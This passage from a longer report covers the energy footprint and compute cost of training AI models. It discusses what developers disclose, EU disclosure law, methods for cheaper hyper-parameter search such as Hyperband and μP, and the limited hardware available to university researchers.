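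Google's emissions were 48 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2019, according to its 2024 environmental report, mainly because of data-centre electricity and the supply chain. That total covers search, video and cloud customers as well as AI training, so it is not a direct test of the forecast. The footprint could still shrink if spending on computing stalls while chips keep improving. Epoch AI considers a slowdown plausible within a few years, since avoiding one would require the leading companies to more than double the industry's annual investment, now about $1 trillion, every year.

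### What developers publish

López-Rauhut and colleagues reviewed the published footprints of well-known language models and found that almost all of them cover only the final training run. The table draws on their review and on one by Morrison and colleagues.

| Developer | What it has published | Development compute |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Electricity and emissions of final runs for the Llama models | Not included |
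| Google | Emissions of final runs for some models; one combined pretraining figure for the Gemma models | Only within a company-wide total |
| Mistral | Life-cycle assessment of two models | Not clearly mentioned |
| OpenAI | Total power capacity of its data centres | No figures for individual models |
| Allen Institute for AI | Electricity, carbon and water for the OLMo models | Included, by stage for Olmo 3 |
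| Kyutai | Logs of 3,534 training runs | Included, by purpose |

Even the published final-run figures are hard to compare. Meta changed how it determined carbon intensity from one Llama release to the next. Google gave a combined figure for its Gemma models. For Gopher, a 2021 language model, Google's DeepMind itemised the computing used for evaluation but left out "compute arising from development, pre-emption, or other sources of inefficiency". Meta's logbook for OPT recorded what went wrong during training, but not the energy each failure used.

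Companies have been more willing to give totals. In 2022, researchers at Meta reported that about 10 per cent of the power capacity of its AI infrastructure went to experimentation, about 20 per cent to training and about 70 per cent to inference. That was before the company built large language models for the public, and the frontier companies' spending now looks very different.

Mistral's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers more than most disclosures. The French company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, and counted hardware manufacturing as well as electricity. Training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and depleted minerals equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony. A 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of CO2e and uses 45 millilitres of water. These figures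 help customers decide how much to use the model, but the totals combine training with use, so nobody outside Mistral can work out the footprint of the final training run, let alone the experiments before it.

### Disclosure law

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that asks developers for the energy use of individual models. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing used. The annex also asks for training time and the number of floating-point operations.

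Providers must give this documentation to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, when it asks, but they do not have to publish it. Open models are exempt unless the Commission classes them as posing systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The wording refers to the model and does not mention failed runs or searches, so a provider could document only the final run.

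The European Commission confirms that the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaches a year later. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus regulation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the amendments postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027 or later and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. They did not withdraw the duties for general-purpose models. The energy requirement is therefore in force as of December 2026, but the public still cannot see the results.

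Other rules require disclosure by data centre or by company. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive makes operators of larger data centres report their electricity and water use each year, and California's SB 253 requires large companies to disclose their emissions. These disclosures don't show how much of the total went into training a particular model.

### Publishing a total-to-final ratio

Morrison and colleagues ask developers to report each training stage, development compute and data-centre efficiency, and ask chip makers to report manufacturing impacts. They want developers who cannot report all of this to publish at least a development multiplier with the figure for the final run. If a company had published a multiplier of 5 with its figure of 310 gigawatt-hours, readers would have known that the whole project used about 1,550 gigawatt-hours. López-Rauhut and colleagues ask for a breakdown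 of whole projects by stage, and they want reviewers to weigh a model's performance against its computing budget, including the hyper-parameter search.

A ratio reveals less about a company's methods than a list of experiments would, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding it. The work is also practical, since the Allen Institute did it for a project with several models and many stages. Deciding what to count is a more serious difficulty. StyleGAN2-ADA's ratio is about 460 or 3, depending on which runs count as final, and the ratio also depends on the unit and starting date chosen.

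A useful disclosure would therefore give the ratio, the electricity used by the final run, the unit, the date counting started, and a list of the runs classed as final. Without those details, a developer could lower its ratio by relabelling experiments as final models.

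## Ways to search with less computing

Hyper-parameter searches become prohibitive if each trial takes nearly as much computing as the final run and every new project has to search again. Developers have spent more than a decade finding ways to avoid both. One of the best-known estimates of AI's footprint was about 19 times too high because small trials were counted as full-size ones.

### The "five cars" estimate

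*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that one search for a better translation network emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about as much as five average cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. Google ran this neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of networks with different designs and keeps the best, and it produced the Evolved Transformer.

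Google's researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. The large version of the ordinary transformer needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, NVIDIA's data-centre chip of 2016. Strubell and colleagues combined the two figures:

979,000,000 × 84 ÷ 300,000 = 274,120 hours on eight P100s

274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 (PUE) = 656,000 kWh

656,000 kWh × 0.954 pounds per kWh = 626,000 pounds

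Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, replied for Google, and their group included everyone who had run the search. The candidates had been proxy runs. Each one used the base-size transformer instead of the large one, which cut the computing per step by a factor of 2.3, and an eighth of the batch, which cut it by another factor of eight. One P100 would have been enough for each candidate:

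979,000,000 × 12 ÷ 100,000 = 117,480 hours on one P100

| | 2019 estimate | Same chips, proxy runs | Google's actual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per candidate | 8 P100s | 1 P100 | 1 TPU v2 |
| Chip-hours | 2.19 million | 117,000 | 32,600 |
| Electricity | 656 MWh | 35 MWh | 7.5 MWh |
| Emissions | 284 tonnes | 15.2 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| Times lower than the 2019 estimate | – | 18.7 | 88 |

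The misunderstanding accounts for the factor of 18.7. The rest of the factor of 88 comes from Google's faster chips and more efficient data centre. Strubell and colleagues had not tried to model these, since they assumed an average American data centre. The 15.2 tonnes may be too low, because it uses their figure of 189 watts per P100. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts for a P100 and its share of the server while training the large transformer, which would raise the middle column to about 24 tonnes.

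Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered across several parts of the original paper. The 2019 estimate itself contained a clue. It put the cost of the search at $943,000 or more on GPUs but only $44,000 or more on Google's chips, and the second figure was based on the speed of the smaller model.

Training the large transformer once took 672 P100-hours. By the corrected estimate, the search of 15,000 candidates used as much computing as about 175 full runs, or an average of 1.2 per cent of a full run per candidate. Part of that saving came from stopping weak candidates early, as more than 13,000 of them failed the first check. Training every candidate for as long as the best ones would have taken 3.6 billion steps. The 2019 estimate already included the saving from early stopping and left out only the saving from small models.

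Google reused the architecture from this search, the Evolved Transformer, in its language model Meena without searching again. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

Strubell and colleagues' other case study needs no such correction because it uses the logs of their own project, a network that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over about six months they ran 4,789 jobs in 123 small grid searches, which took 27 GPU-years. Training one model took 120 hours, and the average job took about 50, or two fifths of a full run. The total-to-final ratio was therefore about 2,000, much higher than for any of the StyleGAN projects, so searches have to be designed to keep computing low.

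The five-cars figure spread after one of the researchers posted it on social media. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, found that 9 of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use still applied the figure to training a language model, though it was never an estimate of that. It is also too low for today's large models, since Google reports 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models and Meta reports 11,390 for Llama 3.

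### Stopping weak trials early

In their review *Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Yu and Zhu (2020) divide search methods into those that pick the settings and those that decide how long each trial runs. The simplest method of the second kind is successive halving. A developer trains the model briefly with many different settings, discards the worst settings, trains for longer with the rest, and repeats until one is left. The original version discarded half each time, but discarding two thirds is now common.

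*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives a schedule that starts with 27 settings, where a full run is 81 passes over the training data.

| Round | Settings in training | Passes for each | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 324 passes, or four full runs, where ordinary random search would need 27 full runs. At 0.87 megawatt-hours per StyleGAN3-R run, the search would take 3.5 megawatt-hours instead of 23.5. If the developer saves each network and resumes its training in the next round instead of starting again, the total drops to 243 passes, or three full runs.

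Four full random trials have a 19 per cent chance of including one of the best 5 per cent of settings, and 27 have a 75 per cent chance. Successive halving gives a 75 per cent chance with the computing of four full trials, provided that the good setting survives the early rounds.

Whether a good setting survives early stopping depends on how soon the losses settle. Suppose two settings will finish with losses of 0.30 and 0.34. A developer can be sure which is better only once each loss is within 0.02 of its final value, which is half the gap. If that takes most of the run, early results are nearly useless and it is better to train a few settings for a long time. If it happens quickly, it is better to start with many settings, but nobody knows in advance how long it will take.

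Hyperband deals with this by running several schedules, from very aggressive to not aggressive at all. When a full run is 81 passes, it uses five schedules, which start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 settings. The last one trains all five of its settings to the end, so it is a small random search. Together the schedules try 128 settings using as much computing as 21 full runs. In a test on handwritten digits, the schedule that starts with 27 settings did best, and Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well.

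Li and colleagues also compared Hyperband with other methods on three sets of small images, giving each method a budget of 50 full runs. Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search on these sets. On photographs of house numbers, though, a method that combined early stopping with a cleverer choice of settings beat Hyperband.

Early stopping fails when the ranking of settings changes late in training. The usual example is a high learning rate, which makes fast progress at first but, as Yu and Zhu point out, is often too high for the last steps. Kurach and colleagues found that GANs with a gradient penalty would probably have improved with another 100,000 steps, so a short trial underrates that method. A short trial can also miss a collapse, because BigGAN's best configurations broke down only after hundreds of thousands of steps.

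### Choosing the next trial from earlier ones

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials rather than the length of each one. The developer tries a few random settings and fits a statistical model to the scores. This model predicts the score of any untried setting and estimates how wrong the prediction might be. The program picks the most promising setting, trains with it, adds the score to the data and fits the statistical model again.

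A common measure of promise is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, counting a worse score as zero. For a bell-shaped prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a best score b where lower is better,

expected improvement = (b − μ) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (b − μ) ÷ σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area to the left of z. Suppose the best FID so far is 5.0. The model predicts 4.8 for one setting, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5.5 for another, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected improvement is 0.20 for the first and 0.38 for the second. The program therefore tries the second, which will probably score worse but might turn out much better.

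Bayesian optimisation usually saves only a modest amount of computing. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, its standard forms did not consistently beat a random search with twice the budget. With many hyper-parameters, it performs about as well as random search, because a few dozen scores give little information about a space with many dimensions. It also did no better than random search on the GANs that Lucic and colleagues tuned.

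The two approaches combine well, because one picks the settings and the other sets how long to train with each. In 2019 Strubell and colleagues noted that researchers in their field rarely used the free software available for better searches, probably because it worked poorly with the popular training tools.

### Extrapolating from small models

Large language models need a different approach because even four full runs are infeasible. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes the usual solution as finding the best settings at small scales and extrapolating them with a scaling law. The series of increasingly large models used for this is called a scaling ladder.

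Suppose a developer wants the learning rate for a transformer with a width of 4,096. They train models with widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, each at eight learning rates, and the best rates are 0.004, 0.0028 and 0.002, respectively. Each doubling of the width divides the best rate by about 1.4, the square root of two, so two more doublings give 0.001 for the full model. At a fixed depth and number of tokens, computing grows with the square of the width, so the 24 small runs together use about two thirds as much computing as one full run.

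Copying a setting directly from a small model to a large one, without testing sizes in between, is risky. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained a simple image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten across these widths, and the rate that suited the smallest network gave very bad results on the largest or made its training diverge.

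A ladder can also go wrong, but the error is often tolerable. If the slope of the fitted line is off by 0.1, the predicted rate is off by 15 per cent after a fourfold jump in width and 41 per cent after a 32-fold jump. A bend in the trend beyond the largest small model is more serious, because the data would not show it. Ladders also help developers compare designs. If one design performs best at the smallest size but its advantage shrinks with every step up, another will probably outperform it at full size.

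### Maximal update parametrisation

Yang and colleagues developed maximal update parametrisation (μP), a change to the network that makes the best learning rate hardly depend on the network's width.

Each value in a layer is a sum of n products, one for each value from the layer before. The weights are random at the start of training, so many of the products cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of n. The standard set-up compensates by giving wide layers smaller starting weights. Updates do not cancel in the same way, because training moves all the weights in directions that lower the loss, and the n small changes add up. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the layer's output changes in proportion to n times the learning rate. A learning rate that suits a width of 256 therefore changes the output 16 times too much at a width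 of 4,096.

μP has a separate rule for each kind of layer because lowering the learning rate for the whole network would undertrain the embedding, the first layer of a language model, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The embedding's changes do not grow with the width, so a rate 16 times lower would leave it nearly untrained. The table shows the rules for a network of width n trained with Adam.

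| Weights | Spread of the starting values (variance) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input, such as the embedding | Does not depend on n | Does not depend on n |
| Hidden layers | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n |

μP also divides the scores in the attention layers by their width instead of its square root. Suppose a search at width 256 finds that 0.001 works best. At width 4,096 the embedding keeps the rate of 0.001 and the hidden layers get 0.0000625, with no new search.

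Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler problem, which is to find the multiplier c that gives the sum of n random numbers, with mean zero and variance one, the best size for some purpose. The size of the sum typically grows in proportion to √n, so if the best c is 0.2 for 100 numbers, it is about 0.02 for 10,000. If c is written as α/√n, the best α is about 2 in both cases, so a single search for α is enough.

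They tested the method at three scales.

| Model | Small model used for tuning | Computing used for tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million weights | 4 million weights, 64 trials | About five full runs | Typical search scored 35.33 (five full-size trials: 35.00) |
| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million weights, 256 trials | About one full run | Beat the published settings |
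| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million weights | 7% of a full run | Beat the published model on most tests |

For BERT-large, a language model from Google, the small model trained 22 times as fast as the full one and ran for a tenth as many steps. Each trial therefore used 1/220 of the compute of a full run, and 256 trials used about as much as one full run. Copying the small model's settings to the full model without μP made training diverge for both BERT and the translation model.

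The GPT-3 result is the most impressive, but it comes from the least controlled comparison. The tuned model's loss on held-out text was 1.98, against 2.03 for a model retrained with the original settings. But the retrained model mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the tuned one used 32-bit arithmetic after the 16-bit version kept diverging. Those differences may explain part of the gain. The saving in computing is clear, since the small model used for the search had 168 times fewer weights.

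Tuning a small model only approximately finds the best settings for a large one. With the same number of trials, tuning the full-size translation model gave slightly better results than tuning the small one, although the gap closed as the number of trials grew. The small model also can't be too small, and Yang and colleagues suggest a width of at least 256, four layers and 5,000 steps.

### Tests of μP in 2025 and 2026

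Later researchers have confirmed that learning rates carry over from narrow to wide networks, but have found limits in other directions. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tuned a learning rate for a 12-layer network on small CIFAR-10-style photographs and used it unchanged on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. μP worked well at the same depth, despite the new data. In a much deeper network, accuracy stalled midway through training, probably because the steps were too large. This is not surprising, since the theory behind μP covers only width.

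The rules also work less well for longer training. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends them to depth and batch size, but finds that the best settings for a short run need adjusting to be the best for a long one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that the rules help mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

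*Summer-22B* (2026), a report on a video model, seems to contradict this. Its developers carried settings from 30 million to 1 billion weights, and from 1,000 to 100,000 steps, with minimal adjustment. If the batch size stayed the same, each small trial used about 3,300 times less computing than a full run of the larger model. They also kept the overall size of the weights constant, which has much of the same effect as weight decay and may be why the settings still worked at the larger scale.

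New kinds of layer need their own μP rules. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, derived them for grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several query heads share the same keys and values. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) derives them for transformers that include state-space layers, which read text by updating a running summary. Each derivation takes expert work, so a laboratory that invents an unusual architecture cannot rely on μP straight away.

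The full set of μP rules may not always be necessary. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* measured how well settings carried over and found that the standard set-up nearly matched μP with one change, a separate learning rate for the embedding layer. This fits the explanation that a single learning rate leaves the embedding layer undertrained.

The theory behind μP is still incomplete. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) provides a formal argument, but according to *μpscaling small models* (2026), proofs exist only for simple cases. Developers who use μP on large transformers therefore rely mainly on experiments.

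### Settings that depend on the data

μP does not work for regularisation, which includes weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training). The right amount depends on how much data there is as well as on the size of the model, and μP's rules know only the size. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) shows what this means for a group with little computing. The physicists, who train networks to replace slow calculations in particle physics, found that only the learning rate and the regularisation mattered much. They could not afford to tune both at every size. They tuned the learning rate on a small network and reused it, but did not reuse the regularisation settings.

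The most important setting for GANs is a regularisation weight. The best R1 weight varied a thousandfold between StyleGAN datasets, so μP would not shorten the most important search. Kurach and colleagues complain that the field had settled on a few values that work on some datasets but may fail completely on others.

The tests of μP described here used language models, image classifiers and a video model, not GANs. A GAN depends on the balance between two networks, and widening them can upset that balance in ways that a rule for one network does not address. BigGAN's baseline was stable but its larger versions collapsed, so trials on small models cannot reveal this problem either. A developer of a large GAN therefore still needs some trials at full size.

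### Recipes with fewer settings

Another way to shorten a search is to have fewer settings to tune. StyleGAN2 includes many tricks that keep training stable or improve the images, and several add settings. For example, one penalises uneven responses to changes in the generator's input, with a weight and a frequency to set. Another mixes two random inputs in some of the images, with a probability to set.

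Huang and colleagues removed these tricks in their 2025 GAN, R3GAN. Its loss uses paired comparisons and two penalties to keep training stable without the tricks, so the search no longer has to cover the tricks' settings.

R3GAN makes the search smaller, but developers still have to choose the penalty weight, the learning rate and the schedules that change the settings during training. The second penalty also adds computation to each training step. A developer with a new image collection would have to try several penalty weights.

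### Starting from a trained model

A developer can also avoid training from scratch by using transfer learning, which starts with the weights of a model already trained on something related. The model then needs fewer steps on the new data, so each trial takes less computing. When the StyleGAN3 team trained on painted faces, they started from a trained network and needed a fifth of the usual number of images.

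*NEVIS'22* (Bornschein, Galashov and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark that scores methods on both their errors and all the computing they use, including hyper-parameter trials. Each method learns 106 image-classification tasks from three decades of research, in the order in which the tasks appeared. Methods that reused what they had learned earlier, for instance by fine-tuning, did best. But Bornschein and colleagues found that current methods could not transfer much from a large number of small datasets.

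Developers can also grow a small language model into a larger one. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes a method that copies the small model's weights into the large one and fills the rest with zeros. It then shrinks the copied weights to keep them from dominating and adds a little noise so that the new weights start to learn. The amount of noise is one more hyper-parameter, but *μpscaling small models* shows that developers can tune it and the learning rate on a small pair of models and reuse both values at full size. The method should save the most computing at the largest widths, but its developers did not have enough computing power to check.

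Hyper-parameter settings can be reused even when weights cannot. Omi and colleagues built default settings for robot and game-playing policies from their earlier searches by pooling the best tenth of the trials on each dataset and taking the median of each hyper-parameter. These defaults closed about half the gap to a full search without any trials on the new datasets.

They also checked how often each default fell in the range of values that worked well on a new dataset. The new defaults did so 61 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the algorithm. The defaults of a popular software library did so 33 to 63 per cent of the time, which was no better than the 52 to 63 per cent for random values from the search range. In these tests, carrying good settings over to new data therefore gave about half of the benefit, and the other half required a search.

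### AI agents that choose experiments

All these methods follow fixed rules. An AI agent can also read the logs of a failed run, work out what went wrong and decide to skip a whole group of trials.

The agent uses little electricity compared with a large training run, but not compared with small trials. At 21.9 watt-hours per answer, the estimate that Stanford HAI cites for GPT-5, a thousand answers would take 22 kilowatt-hours. That is 2.5 per cent of the electricity for one StyleGAN3-R run, but about as much as three six-hour trials on one H100, which take about 7.5 kilowatt-hours each.

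### Whether cheaper trials reduce the total

If each trial needs a tenth of the computing but a laboratory runs ten times as many, it saves nothing. Total computing falls only if the number of trials grows by a smaller factor than the computing per trial shrinks. Several of the savings above are measured against a search that nobody would have run. Yang and colleagues say that tuning a model the size of their GPT-3 is not feasible without their method. In that case the 7 per cent is extra computing, used to get a better model.

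The OLMo accounts are consistent with a rebound but do not prove one. With the same allowance for servers in both, electricity use rose only about a fifth for final runs between the 2025 study and Olmo 3, but about tenfold for development. Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to added training stages, and neither account records how many experiments the institute would have skipped if each had needed more computing.

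A search can still save more computing than it uses if its result is reused, as happened with the Evolved Transformer, although Google might have trained a smaller Meena without it. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips that are always busy, trials that use less computing do not change its electricity bill, but they let it test more settings or repeat the best ones with more seeds.

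## What the costs mean for universities and small teams

The argument that repeated hyper-parameter searches are prohibitive assumes that the number of runs multiplied by the cost of one run exceeds most budgets. For a company, that budget is money. A university group usually has no money set aside for renting chips, only the use of a few of the institution's GPUs for the few months a project lasts. Its searches are therefore limited by how many runs those GPUs can finish in that time.

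### The hardware researchers have

In July 2021 a working group of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing, surveyed researchers in the field about their computing resources. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 312 people. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62 per cent had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they held 85.6 per cent of all the GPUs in the survey. In the year before the survey, 57.4 per cent of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects. The respondents were volunteers and none worked in Africa, so these shares are only a rough guide to the field.

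Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with better access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. On their institution's cluster, 41 per cent of respondents could not run one job across several servers, and some people waited two or three days for a GPU.

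Only 15 per cent had any budget for cloud computing. Buying is cheaper over a machine's life. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. Leaving aside electricity and staff, a university that keeps the server busy for more than a third of the time spends less by owning it. But a group that owns eight GPUs can't use eighty for a week, which would speed up a hyper-parameter search because its many separate trials can run at the same time.

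In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. They also surveyed 229 first authors, and for 140 papers they could compare the number of GPUs reported with the number the researchers remembered using. In 46 per cent of these cases, the researchers remembered using more than they had reported. Some said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments left out of the paper, so published hardware figures miss part of the development compute, just as published energy figures do.

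In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted GPU models and counts from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences. Only 38.5 per cent of the papers gave both. Among papers with usable figures, the median peak speed of the largest set-up rose from 91 trillion FLOPs per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to the peak of four A100s. Only 11.7 per cent of papers in 2025 used nine or more GPUs. Researchers have gained mainly from newer chips and from moving up to between three and eight of them, and few have gained access to a large cluster.

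### The gap with industry

In 2021 the gap in GPU access between universities and companies was smaller than many researchers assumed. Lee and colleagues found that people at large companies had more GPUs on average, but the differences between pairs of groups were not statistically significant. A few people with very large clusters accounted for most of the inequality, which was as evident within groups as between them.

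Later figures show a wider gap, though its size depends on the measure. In the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, academic and industrial teams used similar numbers of GPUs, but industrial teams dominated the upper range of computing speed. Chen and colleagues also found higher median computing speeds in papers with industry participation. Both comparisons probably understate the difference, because companies rarely write conference papers about their largest runs.

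According to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia. BCG, a consulting firm, puts industry's share at more than 90 per cent, citing Stanford HAI's 2026 report.

Allen and Taufer write that the computing used to train notable models has doubled about every five months. Over five years that is a factor of about 4,000, while the hardware used in the median language-processing paper became 14 times faster. The first figure counts all the operations in a training run and the second measures peak speed, but longer runs explain only a small part of the difference. Four A100s would need about 22,000 years to match the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

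The gap in research spending between universities is also widening. Among American departments that grant doctorates in computing, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed.

### One machine with eight V100s

A server with eight V100s is old, but its peak speed of about 1,000 trillion FLOPs per second is close to that of the median set-up in 2025 papers. The table shows how long various amounts of StyleGAN2 work at 1024 × 1024 pixels would take on this server, and what the GPU time would cost at Lambda's current V100 price of $0.79 an hour.

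| Work | GPU-years | Time on eight V100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.23 | 10.5 days | $1,600 |
| Five values of the R1 weight | 1.15 | 52 days | $8,000 |
| 25 random trials | 5.75 | 262 days | $40,000 |
| 59 random trials | 13.6 | 1.7 years | $94,000 |
| The whole StyleGAN2 project | 51 | 6.4 years | $353,000 |

The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days. In that time the machine can finish eleven runs if nobody else needs it and nothing crashes. A doctoral student who wants to show that a new generator beats StyleGAN2 on one set of images needs five runs per generator to tune the R1 weight fairly, or ten in all. That leaves one run, which is not enough to repeat the best run of each generator with another seed, let alone run an ablation or try a second dataset.

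NVIDIA's faster 2021 code cuts a run to under six days and a search over five values to 29 days. Stopping weak trials early would let the same machine test more settings, but a GAN might collapse only after the point at which trials are compared.

Renting five servers instead of one shortens the search from 52 days to 10.5 for the same $8,000. Many research grants could cover that, so a small search for an image generator of this kind is not prohibitively expensive. The 85 per cent of academics without a cloud budget have to wait for their own machine instead. Repeating the whole StyleGAN2 project would take far more computing, and the StyleGAN2-ADA project would keep that machine busy for 18 years.

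### Training language models on academic hardware

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the common assumption that academics cannot pretrain language models by estimating how long it would take to replicate several published models on their survey respondents' chips. For each combination of model and hardware, they timed a few training steps and extrapolated to the full run. They also tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, such as recomputing activations or splitting the model across GPUs.

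On average, the best combination trained models 2.3 times as fast as the median one and 4.3 times as fast as the default settings. Calculating training time from FLOPs and the chips' peak speed alone underestimated it by a factor of about six.

The table gives their best times in days for Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. The RTX 3090 is a gaming card. The last column is the time on four A100s multiplied by five, for a search over five values of one hyper-parameter.

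| Model | Two RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight H100s | Five-value search on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 18 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 billion | 109 | 18 | 4 | 90 |
| 2.8 billion | 1,040 | 71 | 15 | 355 |
| 6.9 billion | 7,157 | 170 | 32 | 850 |

Pythia's developers trained its 1-billion-weight model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With better software and newer chips, the same run takes 18 days on four A100s, or 72 GPU-days. It takes about eight days on a $130,000 server with four H100s, or 108 days on two gaming cards that cost $4,000.

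These times are for replication, because Khandelwal and colleagues reused the original hyper-parameters and left the search for good ones out of their study. The 18 days cover only a final run with known settings. A group with four A100s can repeat Pythia at 1 billion weights within a term. Finding a single learning rate for a new design would take the same group three months at that size and more than two years at 6.9 billion weights. Tuning on small models and carrying the settings over with μP would help if the new design has μP rules.

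### An ablation study with 26 models

Some questions need full runs even when nobody searches for hyper-parameters. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, studied why some language models learn to handle long documents more easily than others. Developers usually add this ability in a short phase at the end of pretraining, long after they have fixed the model's design. The researchers, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion weights on the same data, varying four design choices:

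- how the network rescales numbers inside and around its attention layers;
- whether several query heads share the same keys and values;
- whether most layers see only a window of the latest 4,096 tokens;
- whether the texts in pretraining are 4,096 or 8,192 tokens long.

Developers of the Llama, Qwen or Olmo models had made each of these choices. Each usually did little harm on its own, but combining three or more cut performance on long documents by up to 47 per cent. On one test, the 26 models scored from 29.9 to 56.4.

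A cheaper experiment that stopped before the long-document phase would have missed this, because the models looked nearly the same until then and the best short-text measure explained only 39 per cent of the variation in the final scores. The researchers did save computing by stopping pretraining at 140 billion tokens, whereas current models train on trillions. When they trained two of the designs on 2 trillion tokens as a check, the gap between them stayed about the same.

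Training the 26 models took about 170,000 H100-hours, or about 6,500 each. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens implies about 27 per cent utilisation, which is normal. The cost of repeating the training depends on which hourly price applies. In mid-October 2026, a transaction index stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

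| Price basis | Dollars per H100-hour | 26 models | With five learning rates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 | $400,000 | $2.0 million |
| Transactions, October (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $466,000 | $2.3 million |
| Median advertised, October (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $600,000 | $3.0 million |
| Lambda's large linked clusters, October | 5.54 | $942,000 | $4.7 million |

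The last column is hypothetical. Bertsch and colleagues trained all 26 models with the learning rate and schedule of Olmo 3, which may have disadvantaged some designs. The 170,000 hours exclude early experiments, evaluation and some extra ablations.

Allen and Taufer studied America's 146 most research-intensive universities. In the states that receive special federal support because they win few research grants, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research in a year. Elsewhere the median was $14.9 million. At the transaction price, the 26 models would cost 8 per cent of the $6.1 million, and the version with five learning rates would cost 38 per cent. A group with four A100s would need about 15 years for the 26 models alone. For work of this size, the last premise holds for nearly every university.

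Bertsch and colleagues estimate the emissions at 42.63 tonnes of CO2. They followed the Allen Institute's 2025 method, which left out every part of the server except the GPUs. With the factors from the Olmo 3 account, the same hours come to about 71 tonnes.

### What researchers leave out

Researchers shrink projects that do not fit their hardware. In *Investigating GANsformer*, Adorni, Boelter and Lambertenghi (2023) tried to replicate the GANformer, a 2021 image generator that adds attention to StyleGAN2. The original developers had trained each model for about a week on two V100 GPUs. Adorni and colleagues had one P100, rented through Google's Colab service, with 25 gigabytes of main memory and sessions of at most 24 hours.

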